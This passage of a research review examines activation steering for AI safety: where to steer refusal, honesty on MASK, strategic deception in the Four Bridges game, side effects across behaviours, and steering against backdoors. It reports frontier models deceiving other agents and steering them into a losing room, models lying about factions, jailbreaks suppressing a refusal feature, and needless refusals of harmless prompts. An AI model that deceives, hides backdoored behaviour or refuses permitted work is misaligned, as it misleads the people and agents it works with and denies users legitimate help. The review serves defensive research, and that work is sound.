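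The requests were also direct, with no jailbreaks. A layer that raises the refusal rate from 94% to 100% on direct requests may not be the one that helps most when a prompt disguises its purpose. Xu and colleagues' decoding defence reduced the success of jailbreaks, but it acts on the output, so it involves no choice of layer.

He and colleagues measured text quality only at layer 10. On the harmful requests, grammatical errors per hundred tokens rose from 0.46 to 1.05 with CAA and to 0.64 with the sparse method. In one example, a user asked for a script to steal company data. With CAA, the model began a Python script and then filled it with comments that it couldn't help. With the sparse method, the model gave an ordinary refusal with an explanation.

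Their evidence on harmless text is limited. It comes from BOLD, a set of sentences about groups of people, such as "Many people live in Ethiopia." When they combined the edits for safety, fairness and truthfulness, refusals of these prompts rose from 2% to 6% with either method. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 94% to 96% with CAA and to 98% with the sparse method. With 200 prompts in each set, CAA added eight needless refusals and four useful ones. These counts are small, and the fairness and truthfulness edits may have caused some of the needless refusals.

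Very early layers look risky. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B. In one version, interventions using directions measured at layers 2 and 3 left the model producing only invalid answers. Those layer numbers don't indicate where the edit acted, so this is weak evidence about the depth of the edit. The researchers had no explanation for the failure and didn't report it in the other two versions.

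A model that produces only nonsense gives no harmful answers, so a researcher who counted only harmful answers would rate it as perfectly safe. Abbas and colleagues first tried to detect refusals by keywords, found this unreliable, and ended up reading all the answers themselves. A layer sweep for refusal needs to count at least refusals, harmful answers and broken answers at each layer.

### One direction or several

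In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream, and that strengthening or weakening this direction changes how often a model refuses. This made refusal a popular test case for steering and suggested a common weakness. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* found that different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same "refusal feature", and used this finding to train models to withstand them.

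A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that refusal involves more than one direction. In the ordinary safety-trained model that Abbas and colleagues studied, the largest component of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts accounted for 44% of their variance, which is a lot for one direction among 4,096. Some of the remaining 56% may have nothing to do with refusal, since harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording.

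*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that 28 to 48% of "upstream components" could reproduce 88 to 101% of the effect of refusal steering. About half of the residual stream's dimensions carried the signal. The paper calls this sparse, which is fair compared with the whole network, but a third of the components is still too many for refusal to be confined to one small part of the network.

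A weak result at one layer of a sweep therefore has two possible explanations. Later layers may no longer respond to the edit, or refusal at that layer may be spread over several directions, of which the average vector captures only one. The sparse method of He et al. edits many features at once. It had the highest refusal rate at most layers, but its best layers were the same as CAA's. This makes the second explanation less likely for their model, though the small range of refusal rates makes the evidence weak.

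Steering refusal also reduces fluency. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports perplexity with and without a difference-of-means refusal vector. On the Pile, a large collection of general text unrelated to refusal, perplexity rose sharply with steering, from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B, from 12.0 to 15.8 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 9.5 to 11.5 in Qwen 3 8B. On a set of ordinary instructions, it rose less in Gemma and Llama and fell slightly in Qwen.

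### Needless refusals and conditional steering

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often usually makes it refuse harmless ones more often too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested two features in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Turning up either feature increased refusals of both unsafe and safe prompts and lowered benchmark scores. For the same improvement in refusal, one feature lowered benchmark scores less than the other.

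That comparison has matched controls, but it compares features, not layers. To choose a layer, the researchers trained autoencoders at every sixth layer and found that the one at layer 6 had by far the lowest loss. The low loss shows that this autoencoder reproduces the stream accurately, but not that layer 6 is a good place to steer refusal.

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a detector recognises a harmful request. In its simplest form,

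$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } c \cdot h_{\text{prompt}} > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, $h_{\text{prompt}}$ is the state at the end of the prompt, and $\tau$ is a threshold.

An invented example shows how much conditional steering could help. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Without steering, the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Constant steering raises these rates to 98% and 6%, which adds 18 useful refusals and 396 needless ones. If a detector flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and flagged requests respond to steering like any others, steering only the flagged requests adds about 16 useful refusals and about 20 needless ones.

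The last assumption is too optimistic. The harmless requests that a detector flags are likely to be those that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and a steered model is most likely to refuse the same requests. In the example, constant steering makes the model needlessly refuse an extra 4% of harmless requests. If all of these are among the 5% that the detector flags, conditional steering prevents none of these refusals. The detector may also miss jailbreaks, which are written to look harmless and are where the model needs the most help. Tests of conditional steering therefore need to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and harmful prompts in disguise, because ordinary benchmark questions are too easy.

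Conditional steering also involves two choices of layer, one for the detector and one for the edit. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes an answer, so the detector can read the prompt's final state at any layer, even the last, and switch on an edit at an earlier layer for the answer. The detector works best where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart, and the edit works best where it changes behaviour most. Wang and colleagues found that these two layers differ for emotions.

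Researchers have often treated them as the same. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, rank the layers by how accurately a probe can read the wanted attribute and steer at the top few. They say that the middle layers tend to work best. They do vary the strength with the state, by adding a multiple of the component that already lies along the steering direction:

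$$h' = h + \beta\,\frac{h^{\top} v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\, v$$

This edit leaves a state unchanged if it has no component along $v$. Otherwise, a positive $\beta$ amplifies the component, even if it points in the wrong direction.

Editing only some of the states can limit the damage, as the conditional rotation in *Selective Steering* did. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest, and steered them back towards honesty. Methods that accounted for each state's position along the honesty direction restored honest behaviour about as well as uniform steering, but preserved capabilities better and avoided the repetition that uniform steering built up over long conversations.

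### False statements and lies

A model can say something false because it has the facts wrong or because it misreports facts it has right. Early experiments on honesty mostly didn't separate these two causes. Zou and colleagues looked for directions for truthfulness and for lying, and Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in the same year. The usual test was TruthfulQA, where a higher score may mean that the model has stopped repeating a myth from its training text. That makes the model more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

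MASK, a newer benchmark, asks for the model's belief in a neutral setting and then asks again under pressure to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if the second answer contradicts the first, whether or not the first was correct. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used this benchmark to compare steering at one layer with steering spread over many. They built a direction $d_\ell$ for each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, and added it with a strength that follows a bell curve over the layers:

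$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The centre $\mu$ is near the middle of the network, and $\sigma$ sets how many layers are involved. The layer and strength for the single-layer edits were chosen by a search on a quarter of the benchmark. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting was layer 10 of 32 at strength 2.

The bell curve gave the highest honesty score in six of seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score from 20.8 to 38.0. The table shows results for three other models, including the one where the bell curve did not score highest.

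| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In both Qwen models, the search chose a layer and strength that made the model less honest on the full benchmark than it was without steering. The search probably picked up noise, so these two results are stronger evidence that choosing a layer is difficult than that steering at a single layer is limited. In Mistral, where the search succeeded, steering at a single layer beat the bell curve by almost 8 points.

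Góral and colleagues say the comparison uses a fixed steering budget, but their formula sets the peak strength at 1 and the other layers add to it. With a $\sigma$ of 4 layers, the strengths across all layers would total about 10, compared with 2 for the best single-layer edit in Llama 3.1 8B. The bell curve may therefore perform better partly because it applies more steering in total.

A further test in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did equalise the budget, and the bell curve beat random strengths, equal strengths at all layers, and equal strengths within a band. However, the band surrounded the best single layer, which was layer 10 in Llama, whereas the middle of that network is layer 16. In Qwen, it surrounded a layer where steering had lowered honesty. The test therefore changed both the shape and the position of the edit, and the position might explain the result. The study reports no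 benchmark scores or measures of fluency, so it doesn't show what side effects came with the extra honesty at any depth.

### Strategic deception

According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires a model to represent its own situation, choose actions for their expected consequences, and represent what others believe and how to change it. Benchmarks of single questions hardly test these abilities, so researchers have turned to games.

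In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) have four AI agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, two agents sharing one get a point each, and three or more get nothing. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. The rules contain no instruction to deceive anyone, and that agent can reach the top score honestly by warning the others and agreeing with them on who goes where.

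Eight frontier models deceived other agents in 73% of games on average, ranging from 6% to 100% by model. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, including keeping quiet while another agent heads for the death room. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which actively deceived most often, proposed the death room to another agent in 90% and 82% of their games.

To test steering, they used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and added an honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues at layer 32. The method moves a state to a target position along the honesty direction $\hat d$, and acts only on tokens that a gate selects:

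$$h' = h + \big(m + \alpha s - \hat d^{\top} h\big)\,\hat d$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest training examples along $\hat d$. At $\alpha = 0$, the edit moves the selected states to the honest average, so it still steers the model, but weakly. The table also includes CATCH, a method that trains the model to be honest. Each row covers 49 games.

| Condition | Informed agent deceived | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent got a food room alone |
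|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, $\alpha = 0$ | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, $\alpha = 12$ | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, $\alpha = 24$ | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, $\alpha = 36$ | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

This is a very large effect for a single layer. The vector also carried over to a new kind of task, since Herbster and colleagues had built it from simpler situations in which a model reports on itself. With only 49 games, the true rate could be as high as about 7% even when the measured rate is 0%, so we can't tell from the deception rates alone whether the strongest steering or the training works better.

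At an intermediate steering strength of $\alpha = 12$, deception had dropped by more than half, but another agent still entered the death room in 69% of games. In about a quarter of games at this strength, the informed agent was both honest and deceptive, often directing another agent towards the death room and disclosing the danger later.

The share of games in which the informed agent got a food room to itself fell to 27% at the highest steering strength. Most of the drop probably comes from the agent's more honest behaviour rather than a loss of ability, because honesty training, which adds no vector, lowered the figure almost as much. Casey and colleagues also point out that the other agents responded faster than the steered one and could act on its warning before it secured a room.

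The researchers found no failed game actions and no repetitive messages, but they had limited the agent's private notes to 300 characters to save time. When they replayed recorded games without this limit, the notes became more repetitive as the steering strength rose. The limit therefore probably hid a side effect, which could matter in tasks where a model has to reason at length before acting. The experiment used only one layer, so it can't show whether steering at another depth would have given the same honesty with less repetition.

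A different way of finding the direction failed on a similar task. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), all 38 models tested lied about their faction in a game that rewarded winning. The researchers turned up or down autoencoder features that had been automatically labelled as related to deception, but this didn't stop the lies, and the features were seldom active when the models lied. Changing features related to identity often reduced the text to repetitive loops. Honesty vectors come from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, whereas a label like "deception" may only mean that a feature responds to text about deception. Testing such features at every layer would not have found a layer that worked.

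Steering also isn't always the easiest way to reduce deception. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight frontier models. In GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it fell from 90% to 0%. Deception stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, and Grok often denied knowing anything when asked.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

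Making a model safer in one respect can make it less safe in another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with 17 datasets on harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty and moral judgment. They steered one behaviour at a time in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and calculated how far all the other scores moved:

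$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

$P$ is the set of datasets outside the steered behaviour, and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring gives large shifts extra weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth moves by 20 points, the entanglement is 10, although the average shift is only 5. The measure also counts improvements, so a vector against bias that also made the model less sycophantic would score as more entangled.

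Social behaviours and moral and political judgments shifted most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The largest average shift in either group was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, and the largest single loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so a researcher who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers steered towards compliance, so the results don't show how a vector that increases refusal would affect the other behaviours.

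Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. The table gives this ratio for reducing bias and hallucination in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. A negative ratio means steering made the target behaviour worse.

| Method | Where it edits | Bias | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | All layers | 5.22, 5.46, 6.76 | −0.66, 0.31, 0.49 |
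| Linear artificial tomography | Several layers | 7.05, 1.40, 8.70 | −0.31, 0.19, 0.89 |
| Affine concept editing | One layer | 2.00, 4.08, 2.09 | −0.96, 0.32, 1.16 |
| CAA | One layer | −0.41, 4.14, −0.05 | 0.04, 0.77, 0.23 |
| Principal component | One layer | 1.77, 2.12, 5.18 | −0.79, 1.71, 0.57 |

In each model, the best method for reducing bias edits several or all layers, while the best method for hallucination edits only one. The number of layers may not explain this difference, because the methods also differ in how they find the direction and in whether they add or remove it. The ratio also compares the methods at unequal levels of control. No bias edit improved its target by as much as 20%.

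The search for the best layer covered every second layer between 25% and 80% of the network's depth, because earlier work had found the middle layers more effective. It therefore couldn't test whether steering a very early or very late layer causes less entanglement. The procedure also checked KL divergence on ordinary instructions. The written description says that settings with a divergence below 0.1 are discarded, but this must be a mistake for above 0.1, since the check was meant to limit side effects.

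The direction of a side effect could differ between models. Vectors meant to reduce hallucinations that contradict the given text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Conditional steering didn't reliably prevent side effects. In Llama, conditional steering against the same hallucinations left the model partly jailbroken, much more biased and worse at moral judgments. A defender who adds a truthfulness vector would therefore need to retest refusal in the same model and at the same layer.

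### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Anyone who retrains and shares an open model could add one. Defenders rarely know the trigger, and finding it is hard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and found that some could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour.

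In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown that simple probes could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave. The *Ghost Hunt* team built a steering direction from the same six questions that the probes had used, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

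The probe worked and the vector failed, which fits what Billa and Wang et al. found for other behaviours: a probe can easily detect a property at a layer where steering has little effect on it. A direction built from the trigger worked better, which suggests that steering can affect a backdoor when the direction is right. But a defender who knew the trigger could filter it out of the prompts. Comparing layers for this purpose would therefore be of little use to defenders until someone finds a usable direction without knowing the trigger.

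Honesty steering may still help to expose hidden behaviour, even if it can't remove it. Auditors uncovered hidden behaviours more often with Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector on AuditBench, a set of models that researchers had trained to have such behaviours. A defender could steer the model only during the audit and deploy it unsteered, so damage to fluency would matter less than in a permanent safeguard.

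Harabor and colleagues also found, as Raj had, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. This is especially misleading for backdoors, because steering strong enough to ruin the model's writing also stops it from carrying out the hidden behaviour, so the model can appear successfully repaired on a multiple-choice test.
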